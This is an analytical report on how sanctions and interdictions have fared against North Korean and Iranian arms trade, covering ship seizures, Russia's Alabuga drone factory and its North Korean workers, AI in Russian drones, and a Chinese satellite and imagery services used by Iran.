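In May 2011 a US destroyer followed the *Light*, a Belize-registered ship with a North Korean crew, as it sailed south past China. American officials suspected it of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize, one of the 11 states with a boarding agreement, gave permission for a search, but the ship's master refused to let the Americans aboard. The United States did not board by force, for political reasons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. North Korea had said in 2009 that it would treat interference with its ships as an act of war. After several days the *Light* returned to North Korea.

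The operation stopped one delivery. Because nobody opened the hold, outsiders don't know what Myanmar failed to receive, and North Korea kept the goods and could try again. In August 2012 Japanese officials in Tokyo found North Korean aluminium alloy, of a kind with nuclear uses, on a container ship. The alloy was on its way to Myanmar through the Chinese port of Dalian. The North Koreans were no longer relying on their own ship and crew, and had hidden a small cargo among thousands of ordinary containers.

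Panama's seizure of the *Chong Chon Gang* in July 2013 was more complete. The North Korean ship was sailing home from Cuba through the Panama Canal when Panamanian officials searched it on suspicion of carrying drugs. Under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar they found two MiG-21 fighter aircraft, 15 engines for them and parts of Soviet-made air-defence missile systems. Cuba said the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea was to repair and return them. Because the ship was in Panama's waters, Panama did not need North Korea's permission to search it.

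These were old conventional arms, so the seizure did little to North Korea's ballistic missile programme, but it had more effect on the shipping company. UN investigators found instructions for hiding the cargo and misleading canal officials among the ship's papers, and in 2014 the sanctions committee blacklisted the operator, Ocean Maritime Management. The company responded by renaming most of its ships, and in 2016 the Security Council listed the ships themselves. The Council also addressed Cuba's defence by stating that the embargo covers goods sent for repair, whether or not ownership changes hands (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, 2016).

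### What ship searches miss

Naval patrols cannot catch the small missile parts that North Korea has apparently sent by air. The 2016 rule requires airports to inspect such cargo, but North Korea's airline has flown mainly to China and Russia, so inspections depend largely on the two governments least eager to carry them out.

Much of North Korea's trade never goes to sea. China accounted for 98 percent of North Korea's trade in 2023, according to *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion*, a staff paper by Ayres and Tsering (2025) for a commission that advises Congress on China. The paper cites a RAND study of a North Korean who ran a military purchasing company and managed 20 suppliers in mainland China and Hong Kong over a decade. Most of the components went to Beijing or to Dandong, on the border, before being sent on to North Korea. The company kept doing business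 in China after UN investigators exposed it.

Iran's most notorious alleged supplier, a metals trader from Dalian named Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, worked in a similar way. The US Treasury blacklisted his company in 2006. In 2009 Manhattan prosecutors accused him of using false company names to keep moving money through American banks, and of shipping Iran 15 tonnes of an aluminium alloy used almost exclusively in long-range missiles. Federal prosecutors charged him again in 2014. The government seized nearly $7 million that it linked to his companies and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Li has said he sold only legitimate goods. No American court has tried him, because China does not extradite its citizens.

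If the charges are true, blacklisting forced Li to hide behind new names and cost him several million dollars, but he stayed in business for at least eight years. His value to Iran presumably lay in his contacts with factories, which a seizure at sea would not have affected. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department tried to deal with disposable companies by adding whole Hong Kong addresses to its export blacklist, because so many shell companies had registered there.

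### Watching the sanctions after 2024

Resolution 1874 had also created a panel of up to seven experts to investigate breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and report on them to the Council. Some of its members were Russian and Chinese, which made its findings hard to dismiss as American propaganda but also made its work easier to obstruct from within. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of having a panel report altered. By March 2024, when Russia vetoed the panel's renewal and China abstained, Russia was acquiring munitions from North Korea. Ayres and Tsering cite an estimate that it had acquired between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion worth by October 2024, at least partly by barter.

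The Council lost its investigating staff but kept the sanctions and its committee. The committee amended an entry on its blacklist on 13 November 2026, according to the UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the investigating staff. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands.

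The MSMT's eleven members are the United States and its partners, and they supply much of its evidence. Its September 2026 report on North Korean workers abroad, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), draws on government information and public sources. The team admits that it cannot independently verify everything the media have reported, but it has high confidence in its conclusions. It notified 35 countries in advance so that they could reply, and printed the replies that contained new information. North Korea called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The MSMT can publish as much detail as the panel did, perhaps more, but it has no mandate from the Council, so Russia and China can ignore it with little consequence.

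Ayres and Tsering describe China buying North Korean coal throughout the years after the 2017 ban, when the UN panel was still at work, so the veto that ended the panel did not start the trade. The loss of the panel may have made the trade less risky, however. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered in the absence of UN oversight, with help from shipping networks in China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)).

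They call China the "primary point of failure" in the UN sanctions on North Korea, although Beijing claims to enforce them. China cut trade sharply after North Korea's 2013 nuclear test and voted for tougher sanctions three times in 2017. More recently it has vetoed new ones, let blacklisted North Korean tankers sail openly in its waters, and sent ships and aircraft to harass Canadian, Japanese, Australian and New Zealand patrols watching for smugglers. By November 2025 the US Treasury's blacklist held 366 people and companies with Chinese or Hong Kong addresses under its Iran programmes and 101 under its North Korea programmes. These numbers reflect American enforcement effort as much as Chinese evasion. But Washington was still adding names in 2026, and that October the eleven governments and the EU were still calling for enforcement. North Korea replied that sanctions would not change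 its position as a nuclear-armed state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Whether interdiction worked

Stopping ships has not by itself ended any missile or nuclear programme. Libya comes closest, but it was already negotiating when the *BBC China* was seized. Pollack's delivery counts show that North Korea's missile sales collapsed years before the PSI existed. In the PSI's early years, US officials reported 11 interdictions in nine months, then about two dozen in a year, then more than 30 in all. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of these might have happened without the PSI, and that a rising number could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. The public cannot check the cases because governments rarely name them.

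The evidence on what enforcement costs smugglers is better, though much of it is indirect. North Korean smugglers now switch off their ships' tracking signals, fake their positions and pass cargo between vessels at sea, which takes time and causes accidents. Iran's fleet of ageing, obscurely owned tankers grew from about 70 ships in 2020 to nearly 550 in 2025, many of them carrying Russian oil. This was a large expense, but the trade could bear it. The clearest figures are from banking. After Washington widened its threats against foreign banks that handled Russian business, fees on payments from Russia to China rose as high as 12 percent. By April 2025 Russian banks had built a separate payment network that charged 0.5 to 1 percent extra, so most of the added cost lasted only until traders found another way to pay.

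These searches most consistently produce information. The *So San*'s missiles reached Yemen, but photographs of them became evidence in the dispute over who built North Korea's Scuds. Papers from the *Chong Chon Gang* revealed a shipping network, while investigators learned almost nothing from the *Light*, which nobody searched. Such evidence helps only if a government is willing to act on it, as Libya's was after the *BBC China* was searched. The North Korean purchasing company in China stayed open even after UN investigators exposed it.

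## Iranian attack drones in Russian factories with North Korean workers

Once a supplier has taught its customer to make a weapon, few shipments remain to search. Iran sent its first attack drones to Russia by August 2022, and less than two years later a Russian factory was making the airframes and most of the parts. North Korea's missile customers took much longer to go from buying finished missiles to making their own. By 2026 thousands of North Koreans were probably working in Russia's drone industry, so the Iranian design may be spreading to North Korea, a third sanctioned state.

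The main model is the Shahed-136, a delta-winged drone that explodes on its target. It carries a warhead of up to 90 kg and reportedly flies more than 2,000 km. Russia calls it the Geran-2 and the smaller Shahed-131 the Geran-1. The warhead is far below the MTCR's 500 kg threshold, and Iran never joined the regime.

### From finished drones to a Russian factory

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia needed more drones than its industry could make. Russian officials went to Iran several times that year to inspect its Shahed attack drones, and the two governments agreed first on immediate deliveries and then on a plant in Russia. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a study of satellite images, reports that Iran provided advisers, training, production equipment and a first supply of components. 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) calls this a "franchise" deal with Sahara Thunder,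 an Iranian military company. According to documents that hackers stole from the company and published in early 2024, the price was about $193,000 a drone for an order of 6,000, or nearly $1.2 billion. Russia also gave Iran military and technical support in return.

The factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,000 km east of the Ukrainian border. Builders began two large halls there in 2021 for another project and had finished the exteriors by April 2022. On 5 January 2023 an Iranian delegation visited what the Wall Street Journal called an "empty site", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga*. If the delegation saw these halls, the halls probably had little in them yet.

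The plan was to produce about 6,000 drones by late summer 2025. Iran would deliver 600 of them finished. The factory would make only the airframes for about 1,300 more, and both the airframes and the major components for about 4,000. By July 2023 Iran had reportedly delivered its 600, and workers at Alabuga had assembled 300 more with local airframes and, presumably, Iranian engines and electronics. The figure of 300 may be too high, because builders still seem to be fitting out the halls in satellite images from that summer, and regular production seems to have started around September.

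Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* cites an estimate by the same institute that by April 2024 the plant had supplied about 4,500 drones and could make the airframes and most of the components. It was producing almost 20 drones per working day, or a little over 400 a month, twice the rate in its contract. These figures are consistent with the earlier ones, since a total of 900 in July 2023 plus 400 a month comes to 4,500 nine months later. At that pace Alabuga would have reached 6,000 about a year early.

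In March 2026 CSIS put output at more than 5,500 drones a month, roughly thirteen times the rate two years earlier, though that count may include other models. The site had grown from two halls to up to 116 buildings. *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga* (Cha and Kim, 2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia aims to make 60,000 long-range drones in 2026, or 5,000 a month, along with 50,000 decoys.

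Russia was making most of the Iranian attack drone domestically about 20 months after its first delivery. Iran took about ten years after its first Nodong delivery to fly a missile it had substantially redesigned. But a propeller drone is much simpler than a ballistic missile, and Russia already had a large aerospace industry.

It is unclear when the last Iranian advisers left Alabuga, but by spring 2026 Russia no longer seems to have depended on Iran for finished drones or engines. After war began in Iran on 28 February, Iran had good reason to keep its drones for itself, yet Russia fired more than 200 drones a day at Ukraine between March and May, and over 8,000 in May alone. Stocks of Iranian parts could have hidden a shortage for a while.

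Iran may still have contributed to new designs. A US Army study, *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), describes a jet-powered Shahed that Ukrainian specialists examined in June 2025. The study treats the drone as an Iranian contribution, although Alabuga had been making its own airframes for at least a year by then.

### Who assembles the drones

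In its first years the factory was short of workers. According to a leaked document quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), Alabuga had hired only 16 of the 479 people it needed. According to another, almost three quarters of positions were still vacant in January 2023, especially senior ones. The company began recruiting people aged 16 to 22 in Russia, other former Soviet states and Africa.

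Alabuga promised young women from Africa, Latin America and Asia jobs in services, then took their passports and sent about 90 percent of them to assemble drones, according to The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026), which summarises Cha and Kim's study. Students at a college inside the zone work there from the age of 15, in shifts of up to 12 hours. 38 North cites an estimate that the programme for foreign women brought in at most about 1,000 people, far too few to fill the dormitories Alabuga was building.

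North Korea could provide many more workers. Its government sends them abroad under contract, controls their movements and keeps most of their wages. In 2017 the UN Security Council voted to end this practice and required all countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019. MSMT, the sanctions monitoring team, found that Russia evades this ban by admitting workers on student visas. The Insider reported, citing official data, that Russian study visas for North Koreans rose from 8,616 in 2024 to 35,849. Yet Russia recorded only 295 border crossings by North Koreans in the first quarter of 2025, so at least one of these official figures does not reliably show how many people arrived.

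Estimates of the number of North Koreans making drones also vary, partly because they cover different places. The Japanese broadcaster NHK, citing diplomatic sources, gave the first large figure (Militarnyi, *DPRK Plans to Send Thousands of Workers to Russia to Produce Drones*). Ukraine's military intelligence gave a lower one in November 2025 (Long War Journal, *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says*). The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports a figure from MSMT for the whole drone industry.

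| Date | Estimate by | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | NHK | 25,000 | A plan for Alabuga |
| November 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | About 12,000 | A plan for Alabuga by the end of 2025 |
| September 2026 | MSMT | Up to 25,000 | Drone factories across Russia |
| September 2026 | MSMT | 15,000 to 30,000 | All North Korean workers in Russia at the end of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Cha and Kim, citing Ukrainian intelligence | Up to 12,000 | Alabuga |

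The figure of 12,000 workers in Cha and Kim's study comes from Ukraine, so it does not independently confirm what Ukraine said a year earlier. Ukraine's earlier figure was for workers Russia planned to employ, whereas the study's is for workers who may already be there. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) treats 25,000 as an upper limit, which would be most of the North Korean workforce in all of Russia. North Korea has also sent thousands of construction workers, so the true number in drone factories is probably well below 25,000 unless many more people arrived in 2026.

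Satellite images show that Alabuga had room for North Korean workers. In 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the completed prefabricated dormitories could hold up to 13,840 people. CSIS later counted 67 finished housing units with space for about 20,000. Housing capacity doesn't establish how many North Koreans work there, and in March 2026 CSIS still described the extent of North Korean involvement as unknown.

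A petty theft case provided better evidence of North Koreans at the plant. The Yelabuga City Court convicted Kang Chol Hun, a North Korean, of stealing a credit card and spending $133 with it. Sokolin (2026) found in *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* that the case showed he worked at the drone factory. A Russian court had no reason to invent this, but the case documents only one worker.

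Eleven governments, all of which oppose Russia's war, back MSMT's finding that North Koreans make drones at Alabuga. Global Rights Compliance, a rights group in The Hague, separately reported that Russian brokers had placed North Koreans in factories that supply the war, according to The Moscow Times' *Rights Group Uncovers North Korean Forced Labor Network in Russia* (2026). There is good evidence that North Koreans work at Alabuga, but only weak evidence of how many.

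The workers' pay brings in a modest sum by the standards of North Korea's sanctions evasion. MSMT estimates that each worker in Russia earns an average of $7,500 a year, of which the state takes 80 to 90 percent. If 12,000 people work at Alabuga on those terms, Pyongyang receives $72 to $81 million a year. MSMT puts its total income from workers abroad at $450 to $800 million in 2025.

### What North Korea may take home

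Earlier nuclear programmes learned much by sending their own people to foreign laboratories. North Korea could learn from Alabuga in the same way, provided it has sent engineers as well as assembly workers. Someone who glues wing panels all day learns little about engine tuning, supplier management or testing finished drones, while the people who run the line learn much more.

The recruiter's identity suggests that North Korea wants more than wages. Ukrainian intelligence identified the recruiter as Jihyang Technological Trade Company, also known as Green Pine, which is under international sanctions for exporting arms and has dealt with Iranian defence firms. In November 2024, Kim Jong Un ordered increased production of North Korea's own attack drones. 38 North thought technicians and researchers would probably go to Russia with the workers.

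CSIS thinks it more likely than not that North Korean drone engineers have at least visited the factory. Cha and Kim go further and predict that technicians "will return to Pyongyang with invaluable lessons" (quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory*, 2026). A North Korean drone with Alabuga's changes to the Iranian design, such as the same internal layout or parts from the same suppliers, would be better evidence than this forecast.

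In October 2026, journalists asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whether Russia had shared the technology of its latest jet-powered drones with North Korea. He answered "Yes, of course" but offered no evidence. He said he didn't know whether Russia had also shared ballistic missile technology, but thought so because North Korea had supplied missiles to Russia. The Jerusalem Post's *Russia shares jet-drone technology with North Korea, Zelensky claims*, a Reuters report, describes him as believing that Russia "may have" shared the drone technology. Ukraine examines a great deal of drone wreckage, so Zelensky is well placed to know what Russia is flying, but the wreckage doesn't show what Russia has given North Korea. He also has an interest in persuading South Korea and the United States that the war threatens them.

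Combat aircraft have so far been Ukraine's only effective defense against the jet drones. South Korea would face the same problem if North Korea learned to make them. The transfer of that knowledge is plausible but currently unproven.

### The AI on board

A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch, and it relies partly on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. With a camera and a small computer, the drone can work out where it is by comparing the ground below with stored images, and in the last part of the flight it can recognise a target in the video and steer towards it. A human operator can also steer by the video over a radio link, so the software is most useful when that link fails.

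These tasks need far less computing power than a language model. A network that recognises objects in video typically has a few million to tens of millions of weights, roughly a thousandth or less of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, and can run on a small processor that fits in a drone. This work does not require the data-centre chips that most US AI controls focus on, though those chips can speed up training.

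Ukrainian forces have captured Shaheds with computers that can navigate under jamming, according to the US Army study. The jet-powered Shahed from June 2025 also carried a computer for AI navigation. These examples don't show how common such computers are. Shaheds are cheap and Russia fires them by the thousand, so many may fly without one.

The most advanced case is the V2U, a smaller Russian attack drone of a different family. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, cites Ukrainian examinations that found no equipment for an operator to control it, but enough computing power to recognise vehicles, buildings and people. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in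 combat. She suggests, with less confidence, that the drones fly in groups by using their cameras to recognise markings painted on one another's wings.

Bondar also describes how the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted swarms of AI-controlled drones from 2021, although its large Orion drone lacked the computer such software would need. Ukrainian soldiers told Bondar's interviewers that they had not encountered the swarms. Simpler drones, some first built by volunteers in garages, began using AI for narrow tasks much sooner. Russian developers also adapt foreign open-weight models instead of training their own large models.

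According to the Army study, the four states' cooperation on AI weapons is limited and still in an early phase. China is the main supplier, mostly of parts and software with civilian uses, and Iran contributes drone designs. The study found no evidence that North Korea had offered Russia any AI weapons, and judged that Kim's displays of "AI" drones were probably mostly propaganda. North Korea has more to learn than to offer in this area, and it can learn AI through its teaching agreements with Russia as well as at the factory.

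### Where the parts come from

Bondar analysed 705 AI-related components that Ukrainians had recovered from many types of Russian drones. They included processors, memory and sensors, and most were ordinary commercial parts. Companies based in the United States had designed or made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of all the components.

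This seems to contradict the Army study, which describes Russia as heavily reliant on China and cites a Ukrainian claim that one small relative of the Shahed consists mainly of Chinese AI technology. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Bondar counted brands, and an American chip may be made in Asia, pass through a distributor in Hong Kong and reach Russia through a trader who never mentions the customer. A drone may therefore have an American processor that a Chinese company sold to Russia. One drone model can also differ from the average of many.

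China's own products matter more for other parts of drone production than for the AI computer. CSIS reports that China has supplied Alabuga with components, machine tools and logistics, including a freight terminal seven kilometres from the zone. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*, attributes part of the rise in Russian long-range drone output to Chinese support. In October 2026 The Insider found that a new anti-jamming antenna on the Geran-4 resembled a design by the Chinese company Harxon. The antenna could have been bought, copied or based on a shared design. Beijing denies giving Russia direct military support.

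Russia's drone programme thus shifted from depending on Iran to depending on suppliers in China and diverted American chips. Russia makes the airframe and, by most accounts, many of the components at home, but it still imports much of the electronics. Pakistan and Iran relied mainly on a single state for the Nodong, whereas Russia can replace one trader with another as long as China allows the trade.

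### What the component controls achieved

Export controls on electronics have not stopped Russia from making more drones. Alabuga's output rose about thirteenfold between April 2024 and early 2026, while the United States and the EU kept adding companies to their lists. The controls may still have slowed growth, but the leaked staffing documents suggest that in the first year a lack of workers limited the factory's output more than a lack of chips did.

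The drone's falling price supports the same conclusion. In 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that each drone cost Russia about $70,000, down from about $200,000 in 2022. A shortage of parts should have kept the price up. But mass production and the end of Iran's mark-up probably account for most of the fall, and these savings could hide a premium that Russia still pays for smuggled processors. Even a large premium on a few cheap chips would add little to the cost of a drone.

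The controls did more harm to complicated products made in small numbers. Kronshtadt relied on foreign components, took years to develop each drone and sold mostly to the state, and Bondar says sanctions made all of this harder. By August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. It had also lost an investor, run up debts and promised more than it could build, so sanctions explain only part of its troubles. Volunteers who build small drones also discuss component shortages on Telegram, but they can often redesign their drones around the parts available.

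Export license refusals hurt the Condor II missile program because few companies could make what its builders needed. A Shahed drone needs thousands of ordinary parts that factories around the world make for cars, phones and toys. If a licensing officer refuses an order for a chip, the same chip is on sale in dozens of other places.

According to the Army study, Russia's dependence on imported parts gives the United States an opportunity to interrupt the supply. The best targets would be parts that have few makers and no easy substitute, and the traders who move them in bulk. Most of those traders are in China and Hong Kong, and the UN does not require Beijing to stop them.

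## The Chinese satellite sold to Iran and the question of its AI

While Iran was teaching Russia to build drones, it was buying military technology from China. In September 2024 the Aerospace Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which runs the country's missile and drone programmes, agreed to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for control of a Chinese satellite already in orbit. The Financial Times revealed the deal in April 2026 from leaked Iranian military documents, and The Irish Times also published the investigation, as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*. In December 2026 reporters linked the satellite's maker to an AI model trained on American chips. The evidence for the sale is fairly good, but there is little evidence that the model played any part in Iran's use of the satellite.

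### Delivery in orbit

The satellite, TEE-01B, weighs 112 kg. A commercial rocket carried it from China to an altitude of 545 km on 6 June 2024. The launch company Galactic Energy's announcement, *First flight of the Eros Obit-Retention Stage* (2024), lists civilian uses for the satellite such as forestry surveys and environmental monitoring. Earth Eye, the Beijing company that sold it, offers what it calls in-orbit delivery. It has a satellite launched from China, checks that it works, and then hands control to the customer. Its website mentions one such transfer, to an unnamed country in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Iran joined the initiative in 2021.

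The price covered the satellite, its launch, technical support and data services. Emposat, another Beijing company, agreed to provide the software and ground stations for the satellite's working life. The Guards could use its stations, spread across Asia, Latin America and other regions, to send commands and receive pictures from anywhere in the world. *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous* (Duveiller, 2026), a study for the French institute IFRI, puts the control centre in Beijing. Attacks in 2025 and 2026 hit Iran's own ground stations. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that the arrangement was a "dispersion strategy", because an enemy can't simply bomb a Chinese station in another country.

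Iran also got much sharper pictures. TEE-01B has a resolution of about half a metre, meaning that each pixel covers ground about half a metre across. The Guards' best previous satellite, the Noor-3, had a resolution of about 5 metres, according to estimates based on Iranian claims. A refuelling aircraft 40 metres long would be about eight pixels long in a Noor-3 picture and about 80 pixels long in a TEE-01B picture, which is enough for an analyst to recognise the type.

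The gain for Iran as a whole was smaller. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* points out that Iran already had the Khayyam, a satellite that Russia built and launched in 2022, with a resolution of 0.7 to 1 metre. Russia probably operates it. TEE-01B therefore gave the Guards a slightly better camera than Iran already had, which they could direct themselves.

### What it photographed in March 2026

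According to the leaked logs, the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, two weeks into the war. An Iranian strike damaged five American refuelling planes there, and President Trump confirmed on 14 March that aircraft at the base had been attacked. The satellite also photographed an air base in Jordan and places near the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain and Erbil airport in Iraq, around the times of attacks that the Guards claimed. Other sites it photographed included a container port and a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates.

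Planners use pictures taken before a strike to choose targets, and later ones to check whether they hit them. But the reporting does not link any particular picture to a particular missile. *The War Above the War* (Kasapoglu, 2026), a Hudson Institute report, dates the damage to the refuelling planes to 13 March, so even the first picture in the series could be from before or after the strike.

China's foreign ministry denied the Financial Times report, and its embassy in Washington complained of "speculative and insinuative disinformation". Emposat said on 19 April that it knew of no Iranian or military use of its services. A former senior Western intelligence official argued that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without government approval. That is probably true, but approval of the launch in June 2024 would not show that the government also approved the sale to Iran three months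 later.

### Who built it, and the sixteen chips

The Financial Times named Earth Eye as the builder of TEE-01B, but China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* (2026) reports that Chang Guang Satellite Technology made it for Earth Eye. Duveiller agrees and describes Earth Eye as the declared owner, a middleman that sells Chinese satellites abroad. This account is more convincing because it fits Earth Eye's business, though Chang Guang has not publicly confirmed it. Some reports count TEE-01B as part of Chang Guang's own constellation, Jilin-1, which has more than 150 satellites, even though a different company owned and sold it.

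The link to AI is through Chang Guang. On 3 December 2026 CNBC reported, based on documents supplied by the private intelligence firm Tesari, that Chang Guang had trained an image-recognition model on Nvidia chips. The research had been public since July 2025. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by a team of mostly Chang Guang employees, describes a family of five networks with between 22 million and 1.1 billion weights, trained on 15 million Jilin-1 images.

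Those images didn't need labels. The training program showed the network different crops of the same picture, with altered colours, and in some cases pictures of one place in different seasons, and adjusted the weights until the network gave matching descriptions. It also hid patches of a picture and trained the network to predict how a second copy of the network, given the whole picture, would describe them. Afterwards the researchers froze the weights and added a small extra part, trained on labelled examples, for each practical task.

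In a test on a district of Shenzhen, one of the networks found about 83 percent of the construction cranes, and about 5 percent of its detections were wrong. Yi and colleagues reported no military test, but they list national security surveillance among the uses of Jilin-1. Finding a parked aircraft is a similar task to finding a crane.

Training took 16 Nvidia A800 chips 150 days, or about six and a half years of one chip's time. The 70-billion-weight language model described earlier would need about 500 years of a faster chip. Yi and colleagues compare their model, CGEarthEye, with SkySense, a rival whose developers used more than 80 eight-chip servers. CGEarthEye was better at detecting objects and slightly worse on two tests of outlining features in an image. A company with two servers' worth of chips and a very large picture archive can evidently build good software for reading satellite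 pictures.

*American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that CNBC said it was unclear whether the model had analysed the images tied to Iran's strikes. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that the available records do not establish that Iran used the model. International Business Times' *Nvidia Chips Were Used To Train The AI Of a Chinese Satellite* (2026) goes beyond this evidence by describing the chips as improving the satellite's own AI.

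The dates are also a reason for caution, because the Guards signed their contract ten months before the paper appeared. The reported terms do not mention image-recognition software. Iran could still have benefited if Chang Guang ran the model on pictures before passing them on, or if Iranian engineers obtained the weights, which Yi and colleagues promised to release. Nobody has published evidence that either happened.

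Iran may not have needed the model. A trained person can count the aircraft in a half-metre-resolution picture of an air base within minutes. Automatic recognition saves much more work when thousands of pictures arrive every day, and one satellite watching a dozen or so sites does not produce that many.

### Pictures with the aircraft already labelled

MizarVision did work on that scale. The company, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, combines satellite pictures with flight and ship tracking data, and uses AI to identify aircraft, missile batteries, radars and fuel depots. It posted many of the results on the Chinese social network Weibo. On 26 February 2026 it published pictures of both American aircraft carriers then near the Middle East, according to FlightGlobal. On 27 February, the day before the war began, it published the positions of dozens of American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base.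 Within 48 hours Iran fired on the base and fatally wounded an American soldier.

The sequence is suggestive, but Iran had known for years where the base was. It was less likely to know which aircraft were there that week and where they were parked, and MizarVision made that information public.

The source of the pictures is disputed. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, wrote to the Pentagon that Airbus had probably taken photographs that reached MizarVision before another attack on the base on 27 March. Airbus denied this, according to Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post report, reports that some of the posted images appear to come from Western providers. The American company Planet Labs said it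 had checked and found none of its pictures among MizarVision's wartime posts. A researcher who follows these firms believes MizarVision buys a lot of imagery from Jilin-1. Beijing said the pictures came from open sources and that this was common practice in the market.

Some of these firms make doubtful claims. Jing'an Technology, also from Hangzhou, released what it claimed was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. US officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, said it could not verify MizarVision's claims either.

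### How much it helped Iran

On 8 May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned MizarVision, Earth Eye, Chang Guang and an Iranian arms-export agency. The department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) accuses Earth Eye of providing imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. It accuses MizarVision only of publishing open-source images of US military activity. Washington treated this as an arms-related service, although the posts were public. The department does not mention the sale of TEE-01B, so the listing supports only part of the Financial Times account.

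American officials disagreed on how much the firms had helped. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the Guards were actively using MizarVision's data to improve their strikes, according to an ABC News report cited in United24 Media's *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns*. The Washington Post found officials and intelligence experts divided over whether the Chinese firms' tools were a real threat and whether America's adversaries were using them at all. One official who tracks such technology worried about the firms' intent "even if the capability isn't there yet". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said adversaries were giving Iran information and American forces moved things around in response.

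Kasapoglu makes the strongest case that foreign satellite images mattered. By March, Iran was launching fewer weapons but choosing its targets more carefully, hitting radars, refuelling aircraft and satellite terminals. He thinks foreign satellite data and AI probably helped it choose. But a large radar doesn't move, so an old image would have been enough to find it. Iran also had agents in the region and, according to the Washington Post, targeting information from Russia. Some experts cited by Duveiller attribute the improved accuracy of Iran's missiles since 2025 to China's BeiDou navigation satellites. Outside help is most plausible in the strikes on aircraft, because aircraft move and fresh images would have mattered most for finding them.

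Iran may also have been able to analyse pictures itself. In August 2026 Washington sanctioned Dadenegar, an Iranian firm accused of supporting the military's targeting and damage assessment, partly with commercial Chinese imagery. The US State Department made the accusation in *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) without specifying whether Dadenegar used AI or whose. If the accusation is true, Iran had people who could turn raw pictures into targets without MizarVision's labels.

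### Capability as a service

The Guards did not have to build or launch a satellite, or set up ground stations. Duveiller calls this model "space-as-a-service". MizarVision's posts go further, because they contain the finished output of an AI system. An officer with very little skill can read the number of aircraft at a base off a picture. He does not need the chips, model weights or expertise that are hard for a sanctioned state to acquire, because those stay with the company in Hangzhou.

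Such a transfer is also fast. MizarVision's pictures were useful to an attacker on the day they appeared, whereas Libya spent three years getting a single purchased centrifuge to work. TEE-01B needed a contract and some training, but it was photographing bases within 18 months of the deal. It may have started much sooner, since the published logs cover only the war.

The drawback of buying a service is that the supplier can withdraw it at any time, whereas a missile stays with its buyer. If Emposat switched off its stations, the Guards would have a satellite they could not easily use. Iran could copy a North Korean missile, and Russia learned to make Iran's drones, but a customer who receives labelled pictures learns almost nothing about how to make them.

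### Which control could have acted

The ship searches described earlier could not have stopped this sale, because the satellite went from a Chinese launch site into orbit and the pictures arrived as data. The UN sanctions that Washington now cites were restored a year after the contract. They might cover services that continued after that, but China does not accept them.

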